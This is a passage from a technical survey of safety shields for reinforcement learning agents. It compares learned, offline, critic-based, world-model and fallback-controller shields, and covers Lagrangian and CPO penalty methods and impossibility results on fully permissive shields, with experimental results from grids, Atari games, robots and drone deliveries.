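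The aircraft environment was the exception. The adaptive agent earned slightly more than the agent with the exact-model shield by taking slightly more risk, and its final accident probability was 8.3%, well above the 5% limit in the shield's rule. The shield's pessimism contributed to this. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the intervals along it became narrow. Less familiar alternatives had wide intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route, much as in the example with two routes. The other plane's random movements also made this environment the slowest to learn, so the shield mostly used its fallback rule, which doesn't require actions to meet the 5% limit.

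In the other environments, the shield could usually apply the normal rule after one or two updates. The main exception was the pessimistic shield with Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes had too little data to narrow the intervals enough. The model improved most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes. Later data mainly refined the estimates for transitions the agent used often.

In a run of 10,000 episodes in the antlion environment, the agent almost never left the area around the start with the smoothed point estimate, but reached the goal along narrow paths with either kind of interval. This may be because the smoothing treats a slip towards the predator as being as likely as the intended move in any cell the agent hasn't visited, which makes a route through many unfamiliar cells look very dangerous.

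### How often to update and how far to look ahead

More frequent updates did not reliably help. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the accident probability of the final policy. In the crossroads environment, the final policy had an average reward of 5.12 and no accidents at every update interval.

| Episodes between updates | Gravity | Sinkholes | Antlion | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
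| 250 | −2.32 (0.0%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −10.74 (9.7%) | 14.94 (12.9%) |
| 500 | 2.95 (1.9%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 14.99 (10.5%) |
| 1,000 | 8.27 (3.9%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 14.89 (8.3%) |
| 1,500 | 11.02 (3.5%) | 54.40 (3.6%) | 6.17 (3.7%) | 14.81 (7.8%) |
| 2,000 | 12.92 (8.2%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |

Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 nearly doubled the accident probability in the aircraft environment and turned the antlion agent's reward negative. But in the sinkholes environment, frequent updates gave the highest rewards.

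The fallback rule may account for some of this. Before the agent has any data, every uncertain action can have a worst case in which an accident is almost certain. The fallback rule only compares actions with each other, so if they all look equally unsafe, it allows them all. A pessimistic shield with no data may therefore block very little. A long first period lets the agent explore widely before the shield becomes restrictive, while a short one produces a shield based on just the agent's first 250 episodes. In three environments, rewards fell when the first update replaced the initial shield, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new one.

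If this explanation is right, the case for learning the shield during exploration is weaker, because the shield offers the least protection when the agent is least experienced. A designer with some prior knowledge, such as an upper limit on how often the drone can slip, could start with narrower intervals. Brorholt and colleagues leave the effect of different priors to future research.

The lookahead h had a clearer effect:

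| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: accidents | Gravity: reward | Gravity: accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads environment, a lookahead of up to 75 steps did not change the final policy, but a lookahead of 100 steps eliminated the accidents. The agent makes its only real choice at the start, and the road is 100 steps long. If the risk were the same at every step, it would add up to about 32% over 75 steps, and the shield would have blocked the road. Most of the danger therefore probably comes near the end, where a shorter lookahead detects it only after the agent can no longer turn back.

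In the gravity environment, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. A longer lookahead covers more opportunities for an accident, and the pessimistic reading uses the worst case at every step, so fewer actions stay under the same 5% limit. With a lookahead of 200 steps, the agent earned only about 4% of the unshielded agent's reward. In the aircraft environment, episodes end after 20 steps, so a longer lookahead made no difference.

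To choose h, a designer therefore needs to know roughly how long danger can take to appear, in addition to knowing the graph. The agent may not be able to learn this delay without having accidents.

### Shields from recorded data

Sometimes the agent can't explore and has only a record of past behaviour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a shield for this case, which Brorholt and colleagues later adapted for exploration. The original shield also requires a known graph, along with lists of the unsafe states and target states. The safety rule is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state.

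The method computes Hoeffding intervals from the recorded transitions and uses them to find each action's worst-case probability of satisfying the rule, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this probability is above 1 − θ. If the record contains no examples of an action, its intervals run from almost 0 to 1, and the shield blocks it unless even its worst possible outcome is safe enough. The shield cannot revise this decision without further exploration.

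Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows also meets the threshold in the true system. They set δ to 0.1, for a confidence of 90%. The proof follows the argument in section 3.

The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. When a state has none, the method uses a fallback rule like the one described above, and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers single actions and not whole runs, because permitted risks can add up. An agent could also take only allowed actions and stay forever in states from which the target is reachable, without ever reaching it as the rule requires.

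Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that try to improve on the policy that produced the data (the baseline). They aim for a new policy that, with high probability, earns at least the baseline's reward minus a small margin. One of them, SPIBB, copies the baseline's probability for every action that appears too rarely in the data and optimises only the rest. This is reasonable if the baseline is safe, but if it is unsafe, the new policy can repeat its unsafe behaviour.

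The shielded version first corrects the baseline by setting the probability of every blocked action to zero and dividing the freed probability equally among the allowed actions. If the baseline chooses four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the shield blocks the last two, the corrected probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. SPIBB then improves on this corrected baseline, and its performance guarantee is relative to it. If the shield has blocked high-reward actions, the new policy may therefore collect less reward than the operators' original policy.

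The experiments covered SPIBB and DUIPI, which penalises actions with uncertain values, and used four environments: randomly generated MDPs with traps, a boat that earns more reward the closer it gets to a waterfall, an icy 8-by-8 grid with holes, and a Pacman maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states. The threshold θ was 0.01 in Pacman and 0.2 in the others. Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward and the average of the worst ten runs.

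With little data, the shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones on both measures, and the gain was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst ten shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar rewards, so the shield's caution did not prevent the agent from learning good policies in these environments. But on the icy grid, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes without reaching the goal.

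The study infers safety from rewards rather than reporting accident probabilities. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these environments, so a negative average reward proves that accidents happened, but a positive average could still include a few. In the randomly generated MDPs, the shielded methods' average reward started slightly below zero, probably because many actions there carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap.

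In some environments, the corrected baseline earned less as the dataset grew. With little data, wide intervals made most risky actions fail the threshold, so the shield was much stricter than its nominal value of 0.2. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed, including some that were worse for the agent. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and kept them fixed. A designer who tunes θ on a small dataset may need to lower it as more data arrive.

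## Methods that need no table of transition probabilities

The shields described so far depend on a table with an entry for every state and action. This works for a grid with 225 cells, but a robot's state consists of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. Balancing a pole on a moving cart involves four such quantities, and dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states. A simulated hopping robot has 11, which gives 10²² states. No simulator could draw a thousand samples for every entry. Images are harder still, since a 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. An agent may never see exactly the same image twice, so almost every count in the table would be 0 or 1.

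A safety abstraction can make the table smaller, but only if someone knows which facts matter for safety and can extract them from the image. A neural network can instead learn to predict risk directly and estimate the risk of a new state from similar states in its training data. This is the strongest argument for doing without a table. But the network's predictions don't come with the confidence intervals that counting provides, so a designer needs some other reason to trust them.

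### Penalties instead of a shield

An agent can also learn to respect a limit without a shield. In a constrained MDP (section 3), the agent looks for a policy π with a high expected total reward R(π) and an expected total cost C(π) of at most d, where an accident might cost 1. Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier. The agent tries to

maximise R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

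After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises λ if the measured cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Neither formula contains transition probabilities, so the method also works with images and continuous states.

The worked example from section 1 illustrates why such an agent may meet the limit only on average. Suppose the limit is 0.25, the agent is always careful in R, and it picks "risky" in L with probability x. Its objective is then

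0.5x − λ · (0.5x − 0.25).

If λ is below 1, the best x is 1, and the accident probability is 0.5, twice the limit. If λ is above 1, the best x is 0, and the agent earns no reward. The correct answer, x = 0.5, is optimal only when λ is exactly 1, and then every other x is equally good. λ can keep oscillating around 1 while the agent alternates between too much risk and none. The average accident probability over many updates approaches 0.25, but the policy's accident probability at any given moment may be far from that.

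The multiplier also takes time to reach 1. If it starts at 0 and η is 0.1, each batch raises it by 0.025, so the agent takes the full risk for 40 batches. At 1,000 runs per batch, that is about 20,000 accidents. A larger η shortens this period but makes the later swings wider. PID-Lagrangian methods are designed to dampen the swings by also adjusting the multiplier according to how quickly the cost is changing.

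Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into every update. It looks for a new policy that

maximises the estimated reward, subject to estimated cost ≤ d and distance from the old policy ≤ δ.

The estimates come from runs of the old policy, so they are accurate only for policies that behave similarly. CPO therefore limits how far the new policy can be from the old one, and the permitted area is called the trust region. If an update leads to a policy that breaks the cost limit, a repair step brings the cost back down. *ProSh* notes that the accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and that individual updates have no formal guarantee, even late in training.

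Penalty methods and CPO depend on the expected cost of the current policy. Anyone with a simulator can check this cost for the final policy by freezing the policy and running it many times. For example, 299 runs without an accident show with 95% confidence that the accident probability per run is at most 1%. Penalties are therefore a reasonable choice if all training happens in a simulator and only the final policy matters. They are much less suitable if the agent trains on a real machine or keeps learning after deployment.

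### A learned critic in place of the safety bound

*ProSh* adds a shield to the constrained problem and aims to keep the agent within its limit during training too. As in section 2, each state s has a remaining budget, here called x. The safety bound β can't be computed without transition probabilities, so a neural network called the backup critic replaces it. Its output Q(s, a) estimates the lowest expected cost any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. Another network, the backup actor, learns to choose the action with the lowest estimated cost.

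The agent announces a budget y(a) for each action it might take, instead of one for each possible next state. If ρ(a) is the probability of choosing action a and γ_c is the discount factor for costs, a policy is "shielded" when it meets two conditions:

- Every action's budget covers its estimated minimum cost: y(a) ≥ Q(s, a).
- The average budget is affordable: γ_c · Σ ρ(a) · y(a) ≤ x.

If the agent can't afford even the cheapest action, it must take the backup action and give it whatever budget is left.

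When a proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the backup action to stay within it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 5, the proposal would use 8 and the backup action would use 2. The shield then chooses each with probability one half, which uses 5 on average, whereas the program in section 4 would have discarded the proposal. Since the mixture changes smoothly with the proposal, the shield can serve as the last layer of the agent's neural network, and the agent can learn how its proposals affect the result.

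After the agent takes action a and reaches s′, its new budget is

x′ = y(a) − Q(s, a) + V(s′),

where V(s′) is the critic's discounted estimate for the cheapest action in s′. Every possible next state thus receives its estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus, y(a) − Q(s, a). This is very similar to the common margin in section 4 and has the same drawback: the agent can't save its budget for the states where risk earns the most reward. *ProSh* therefore proves that its shield preserves the best achievable reward only for deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome and there is nothing to divide. For other environments, it suggests learning an additional function that estimates where risk is most worthwhile.

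The safety theorem does cover random environments. If the starting budget x₀ is large enough for the backup action, every shielded policy satisfies

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c).

Here Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The formula for the new budget uses two of the critic's estimates, so the budget can come out too high by up to 2Δ at every step. Adding up these errors with discounting gives the fraction. (The proof in the appendix has x₀/γ_c in place of x₀, which makes a difference of only half a percent in the experiments.)

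The experiments use a discount factor of 0.995, which makes the error term 400Δ. To guarantee a cost of at most 10 with a starting budget of 9, the critic must be accurate to within 0.0025 everywhere. If Δ is 0.025, the error term alone equals the limit of 10. A designer can lower the starting budget to compensate, but needs to know Δ to decide by how much.

Nobody can measure Δ directly, because that would require knowing the true minimum cost for every state and action. If the simulator can be set to chosen states, a tester could run the backup policy many times from some of them and compare its average cost with the critic's estimates. This would expose some errors, but Δ is the largest error anywhere, including in states the tester didn't try. *ProSh* cites results showing that Δ shrinks to zero under certain conditions, such as when an agent with a table of values explores enough. These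 results don't give the size of Δ at a particular point in training, and it is likely to be largest at the start, when the critic has seen little data.

Exploration weakens the guarantee further. If the agent follows an arbitrary policy in 1% of its steps and each step costs at most 1, the expected cost can be up to 134 higher under the corresponding theorem, when the maximum possible is 200. In the experiments, the agent added random noise to all its actions, so any safety during training was an empirical result that the theorem did not guarantee.

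That good result came from experiments on six robot-control tasks, each run three times for about a million steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot exceeds a speed limit in the speed tasks (Half Cheetah and Hopper), or is in contact with an obstacle or a forbidden area in the navigation tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Cost during training with ProSh | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | always below the limit | higher than CPO |
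| Hopper | 10 | always below the limit | similar to CPO |
| Point Circle | 10 | below the limit after a short initial period | similar to CPO |
| Car Circle | 10 | below the limit after a short initial period | very slightly lower than CPO |
| Point Goal | 5 | below the limit on average, but not reliably | lower than CPO |
| Car Goal | 5 | above the limit only if the standard deviation is added | slightly lower than CPO |

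CPO exceeded the limit at some point in all six tasks. The closest competitor on safety was PPO-Saute. It also adds the remaining budget to the state, but it reshapes the reward instead of restricting actions. PPO-Saute stayed within the limit in at least five of the tasks and earned the highest reward in Hopper, but it earned almost no reward in the two Goal tasks.

These limits differ from the accident limit in section 1. A cost limit of 10 allows several violations in an average run, and discounting makes late violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.995, an accident at step 500 counts 8% as much as one at the start. The experiments therefore demonstrate control over frequent, minor violations, which is easier to learn from data than control over a single rare accident.

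### Checking imagined futures

A critic reduces the whole future to one number. An earlier method simulates possible futures instead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a world model, which is a neural network that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change. The designer only has to supply labels for which states are unsafe. Before each action, the shield does the following:

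1. It uses the world model to simulate 512 futures of 15 steps, with the agent's own policy choosing the actions.
2. It predicts the cost of each future, using critics to extend the lookahead to 30 steps.
3. It allows the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe. Otherwise, a backup policy that has learned to minimise cost takes over.

The shield is meant to keep the risk over these 30 steps below 10%, with nine of those percentage points reserved for estimation error. This method's predecessor, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), explains that "approximate" refers to both the learned model and the random sampling.

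The guarantee depends on both approximations. According to the theorem, the estimated risk is within ε of the true risk, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of simulated futures is at least

(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

and, in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε/n of the true one in total variation. Here n is the number of steps ahead. With ε = 0.09, 512 futures give a confidence of only about 75%, though simulating more would fix this. The accuracy requirement is much harder to meet. With n = 30, the model can be off by at most 0.003.

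Goodall and Belardinelli also give a formula for how much data a simple counting model needs to reach a given accuracy. For a grid with four actions and four possible next states, getting the error down to 0.003 takes about 11.5 million tries of each action in each state. Their agents trained for 10 million steps in total. They suggest that the model may need this accuracy only in states that matter for safety. A tester could compare predicted and actual accident rates from selected starting points, but nobody can verify the condition for every possible image.

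They tested the shield on five Atari games, with one training run for each. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

| Game | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | Look-ahead shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

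In every game, the shielded agent had fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, with reductions of 21% to 97%. The shield also raised the best score in Seaquest from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because avoiding damage helps the player score. In Enduro, however, two other algorithms without a safety mechanism had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The world model, critics and backup policy start untrained, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training.

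In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) applied the method to robots that navigate from camera images. With the shield alone, results varied widely. They suspect that the agent kept heading for the goal through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the robot never learned to go around. Adding a cost penalty to the agent's objective made learning more stable. In three tasks, the shielded agent with the simplest such penalty had 43% to 63% fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent, but it earned less reward and still had more than 9,000 violations in each task.

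### Supplying a trusted fallback

An agent that must learn its own backup policy has no reliable protection at first. If the designer supplies a safe fallback, the shield can rely less on the learned model.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) takes this approach for small grids. Dyna-Q is Q-learning (section 5) with extra training in a learned model. The shield needs a fallback controller and a list of the possible next states for each action, but not their probabilities. If the agent's preferred route could become unsafe within the next N steps, the program makes a temporary copy of the action values for nearby states. It updates this copy by training in the learned model with the shield switched on, then picks the action with the highest updated value.

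The learned model influences only the choice among safe actions, so its errors can reduce the reward but can't cause an accident. Safety depends on the fallback controller and on whether the list of next states is complete. An engineer who understands the system can check both, as with the classical shield in section 1.

In one test, Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a grid and then placed obstacles across its route. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with a stop, it got stuck. With the predictive shield at N = 1, it went around the obstacles, taking about 6% more steps than the shortest route. At N = 2 the detour was slightly shorter, but the computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The method needs no transition probabilities, but it still uses tables, and the grids had at most 49 cells, so it does not solve the problem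 of scale.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a trusted fallback in systems with continuous states. It predicts how the state will change after an action using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives each prediction a margin of error, which grows with distance from the data.

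The designer supplies a backup controller, such as a formula for bringing a tilting pole upright, and an invariant set, which is a region where the backup controller can keep the system forever despite any disturbances. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then acted for several steps (20 by default). For each step, the shield computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with a probability of 99.99%. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

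The agent starts in the invariant set, and every action the shield allows leaves a way back to that set. If the shield rejects the agent's next proposed action, the backup controller can follow the way back that the shield has already checked.

The Gaussian process makes very small risks practical to check because the ellipsoids can be computed with formulas. Using simulation to verify with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.0001 would take about 46,000 accident-free runs before every action.

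The lower bound on safety is one minus the sum of the risks permitted at each step. At 0.0001 per step, it is 98% for an episode of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000. But this calculation treats all 20 predictions in a check as a single event. If each could fail separately with a probability of 0.0001, the union bound from section 3 would give a risk of up to 0.002 per check, and the guarantee for 200 steps would fall to 60%.

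The bound also rests on several assumptions:

- The backup controller really does keep the system inside the invariant set.
- Small changes in the state or action have limited effects.
- The Gaussian process is well calibrated, so its true errors stay within its stated margins.
- The predicted states approximately follow a normal distribution.

Comparing predictions with outcomes in fresh data tests the calibration, at least in the states the data cover. In the longer version of their paper, Goodall and Belardinelli tested the predictions for normality. The predictions passed at most of the listed steps in a pole-balancing task, but failed at 13 of 21 in a task with one obstacle. The tests used samples from the learned model instead of the real system, so they assessed the normal approximation but not the model itself.

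The invariant set is harder to check without a model. In most of the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller and the invariant set from the environment's equations of motion, which the agent didn't know. An engineer who knows the equations can verify the set in the same way, but someone who has only a simulator can't prove that the system will stay inside it forever.

The table gives the average reward at the end of training in four of the ten environments, with the probability of a safe episode in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian combines the learning algorithm from section 4 with an adjustable penalty.

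| Task | Recovery shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Drive up a mountain | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Steer around an obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test episode in all ten environments, though it had some accidents early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. In the first task, it earned about 80% less reward than CPO. In a noise-free version of that task, two agents whose shields used the exact equations of motion also earned far less than CPO, so much of the loss probably comes from relying on a fallback rather than from uncertainty about the dynamics.

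For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli estimated the invariant set from 256 simulated runs per candidate region. The largest region that passed was so small that the shield classified almost every state outside it as unrecoverable. The backup controller therefore took over at every step, and the robot earned 1,000 points by standing upright for 1,000 steps without hopping forward.

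## Can a shield be both safe and fully permissive?

The shield for the hopping robot kept it safe by hardly letting it move. Ideally, a shield would interfere only with policies that exceed the accident limit. Two papers from May 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this is possible because they define a shield differently. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any accident limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which no shield is both safe and fully permissive. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove that their budget shield admits every safe policy. This result is exact when the safety bound β is exact and approximate otherwise.

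### Why one path is not enough

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the agent's history and its current choice, which is a probability distribution over actions, and either passes on the choice or replaces it. The history contains the states visited, the actions taken and the agent's earlier choices. A shield is safe if every policy stays within the accident limit under the shield, and fully permissive if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. When the limit is zero, the classical shield is both safe and fully permissive.

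The worked example from section 1 is enough to prove that this fails for a limit of 0.5. The system moves to L or R with equal probability, and "risky" always causes an accident. Consider three agents:

- The L-agent is risky in L and careful in R. Its accident probability is 0.5, so it is safe.
- The R-agent is careful in L and risky in R. It is also safe.
- The reckless agent is risky in both states and is certain to have an accident.

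Suppose a shield is fully permissive. When the L-agent reaches L and chooses "risky", the shield must allow it. In L, the reckless agent has the same history and makes the same choice as the L-agent, so the shield must allow that too. In R, the reckless agent has the same history and makes the same choice as the R-agent, so the shield must again allow "risky". The shield therefore never blocks the reckless agent, which means it is not safe.

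Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other limits by adding a random step at the beginning. For a limit of 0.1, the system could have an accident at once with probability 0.05, end safely with probability 0.85, and enter the original system with probability 0.1. The total accident probability is within the limit exactly when the risk inside the original system is at most 0.5, so the same argument applies.

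The proof uses a property that Heck and colleagues call history mixing. If a shield allows several policies, it also allows any policy whose possible histories could each have come from one of them. The reckless agent is such a mixture of the L-agent and the R-agent. A more accurate model or a faster computer would not help, because the missing information is what the agent would have done in a state it did not reach.

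### How an announcement changes the problem

The budget shield gets this information by requiring the agent to announce a violation budget for both L and R before the system moves to either state. The L-agent announces 1 for L and 0 for R, and the R-agent announces the reverse. The reckless agent would need a budget of 1 in both states, which the shield rejects because the expected budget would be 1. It can copy the L-agent's announcement, but then the shield forces it to be careful in R. It can't copy both announcements, so the impossibility proof no longer works.

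Any other safe policy also passes through the shield unchanged if it outputs its own future accident probabilities (section 2). If β is slightly too high, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues show that some permitted policy still behaves identically to the original with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction from section 2. When the shield uses intervals, a policy counts as safe only if it is safe in every plausible model.

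However, the budget shield doesn't accept every announcement that a safe agent might make. Suppose the L-agent announces a budget of 0.5 for each state. Its actions are as safe as before, but in L the shield now limits the probability of "risky" to 0.5. If the announcement counts as part of the policy, the shield blocks some safe policies and the impossibility theorem applies. An L-agent and an R-agent that make the same announcement are both safe, and any shield that leaves both unchanged would also allow a reckless agent with that announcement. The budget shield therefore meets a weaker requirement than the one that Heck and colleagues prove impossible. It guarantees that each safe policy has at least one acceptable announcement, which is enough to preserve the best achievable reward.

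Neither paper discusses the other's theorem. Heck and colleagues cite only the 2025 version of the budget shield, in half a sentence about policies that account for their own safety budget. The 2026 paper on budget shields doesn't cite them. But Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall already stressed in 2025 that their shield constrains the agent in an enlarged system rather than the original one, and that this lets it preserve the best reward.

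A shield that needs only the history and the current choice works with any agent, including a finished one whose inner workings are unknown. Because of the announcement, a budget shield needs an agent that can divide its budget sensibly, or a program that does so for it. The program in section 4 uses a fixed rule, the common margin, so the budgets depend only on the history and the agent's choices, and the impossibility theorem applies to that implementation. In the worked example, the rule gives L and R a budget of 0.5 each, and the shield blocks the L-agent even though it is safe.

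### Guessing what happens on other paths

Without an announcement, a shield needs an assumption about how the agent would have acted on the paths that the system didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic one, which assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken:

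Σ Pr(history up to step k) · [risk of the choice at step k − m(sₖ)].

The risk of a choice is the average risk of its actions, and m means the same as in section 1. The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below p − m(start). Otherwise the agent must take one of the safest actions.

In the three-stage vehicle example from section 2, the limit is 0.2 and m(start) is 0.1, which leaves an allowance of 0.1. Going fast in stage 1 uses 0.09. Going fast again in stage 2 would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which exceeds the remaining 0.01, so the shield blocks it. The shield therefore correctly lets a vehicle that doesn't randomise go fast once but not twice.

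But suppose the vehicle goes fast in stage 1 with probability 0.5, and always goes fast in stage 2. The total is 0.0855 if it went fast in stage 1 and 0.09 if it went slowly. The shield allows both, although the overall accident probability is 0.2305, because it checks each path as if the vehicle would have been careful on the other one. In the worked example, it allows "risky" in both L and R, and an accident is certain. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield allows every safe policy, but its only safety guarantee is that the choices along any single path are compatible with some safe policy.

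The pessimistic shield gives the agent credit for being safer than the most dangerous policy. Let M(s) be the highest accident probability that any policy could cause from s, and let p be the limit on accident probability. The agent needs a credit of M(start) − p before the shield allows anything other than the safest actions. For the vehicle, M(start) is 0.271, so the required credit is 0.071. Going slowly in stage 1 lowers the highest possible accident probability to 0.19. This gives the vehicle a credit of 0.081, so it can go fast in stage 2. The shield doesn't let it go fast in stage 1, even though going fast and then slowly is within the limit.

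This shield is always safe, and it blocks a choice only if the agent's choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy. It can still be very restrictive. In the worked example, it never allows "risky", because the agent might have chosen "risky" in the other state too.

### Building a safe shield from recorded choices

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. In the worked example, every saturated shield allows "risky" with probability up to x in L and up to 1 − x in R, for some x between 0 and 1. This is the same as fixing the budgets in advance at x for L and 1 − x for R, a division that a budget shield leaves to the agent.

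A saturated shield isn't necessarily useful. With x = 1, the agent can earn the full reward of 0.5, but with x = 0 it earns nothing, because only L offers a reward. A designer also can't avoid choosing a saturated shield by allowing everything that at least one of them allows, because Heck and colleagues prove that this combination produces the optimistic shield.

They also prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof doesn't provide a way to compute one. Instead, they approach one step by step, using recorded choices and the histories that led to them:

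1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next recorded choice and tentatively allow it, together with the choices that led up to it.
3. Compute the highest accident probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the enlarged shield if this probability is within the limit, and otherwise return to the previous one.

Every shield in this sequence is safe, but which choices it allows depends on the order of the records. In the worked example, if the first risky choice on record was in L, the shield allows it and then rejects the same choice in R. If the first one was in R, allowing it uses up the whole risk limit, and the agent can never earn a reward. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early records with another shield, so that less useful choices don't use up the available risk.

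An offline shield uses an existing log. An online shield starts without data and learns from the agent's proposals, so it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode. It can't safely allow the choice within the same episode, because an agent that reached L would then be allowed to take a risk there, and so would an agent that reached R. Either permission would be acceptable alone, but together they would make an accident certain.

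Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which evaluate a choice using only the current state. These need less storage and can use information from one history for all the others that lead to the same state.

### How much the constructed shields allow

The experiments covered four systems: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a power manager that must serve requests before its battery runs out (797 states), and two drone deliveries (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each system, Heck and colleagues tested three agents: one that pursued reward without regard for safety, one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They used three accident limits per system and built the offline shields from a million recorded steps.

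The table gives the results for the reward-seeking agent with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the accident probability, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The subtractive shield is the variant of Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield from section 2.

| System | No shield | Classical | Subtractive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% | 12.5%, 74% |
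| Power manager | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 9.7%, 91% | 15.5%, 92% |
| Small drone delivery | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Large drone delivery | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% | 0%, 16% |

The offline shield was far more permissive than the classical one, and its accident probability reached the limit in both drone deliveries. The online shield was only slightly more restrictive than the offline one, so a designer doesn't need to collect a log first. The subtractive shield did well in the large drone delivery but blocked nothing in the power manager or the small drone delivery, where the accident probability stayed above the limit.

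The advantage was smaller with stricter limits. In the small drone delivery with a 1% limit, the offline shield allowed 21.8% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, compared with 20.7% for the classical shield.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields were of little practical use. With the random agent in the corridor and a limit of 5%, the optimistic shield let the accident probability reach 73%. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same actions as the classical shield in every test.

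A constructed shield can also block an agent that is already safe. In the small drone delivery system, the timid agent had an accident probability of 1.4% without a shield, well below the limit of 20%, but the offline shield still blocked 14.5% of its actions. For the random agent in the same system, the offline shield allowed 72% of actions even with a million recorded steps, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so its old records seldom apply to a new run. The memoryless shield allowed 81%.

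For the reward-seeking agent, the number of allowed actions was close to its final value after 40,000 recorded steps in every system except the small drone delivery. The required computation was also moderate. Including the simulation itself, the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800. The online shield slowed considerably with longer episodes, falling in the small drone delivery from 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. The online and offline shields needed 40 to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most 11 for the classical shield. They needed more for the small drone delivery than for the large one because they store recorded choices rather than a table of all states.

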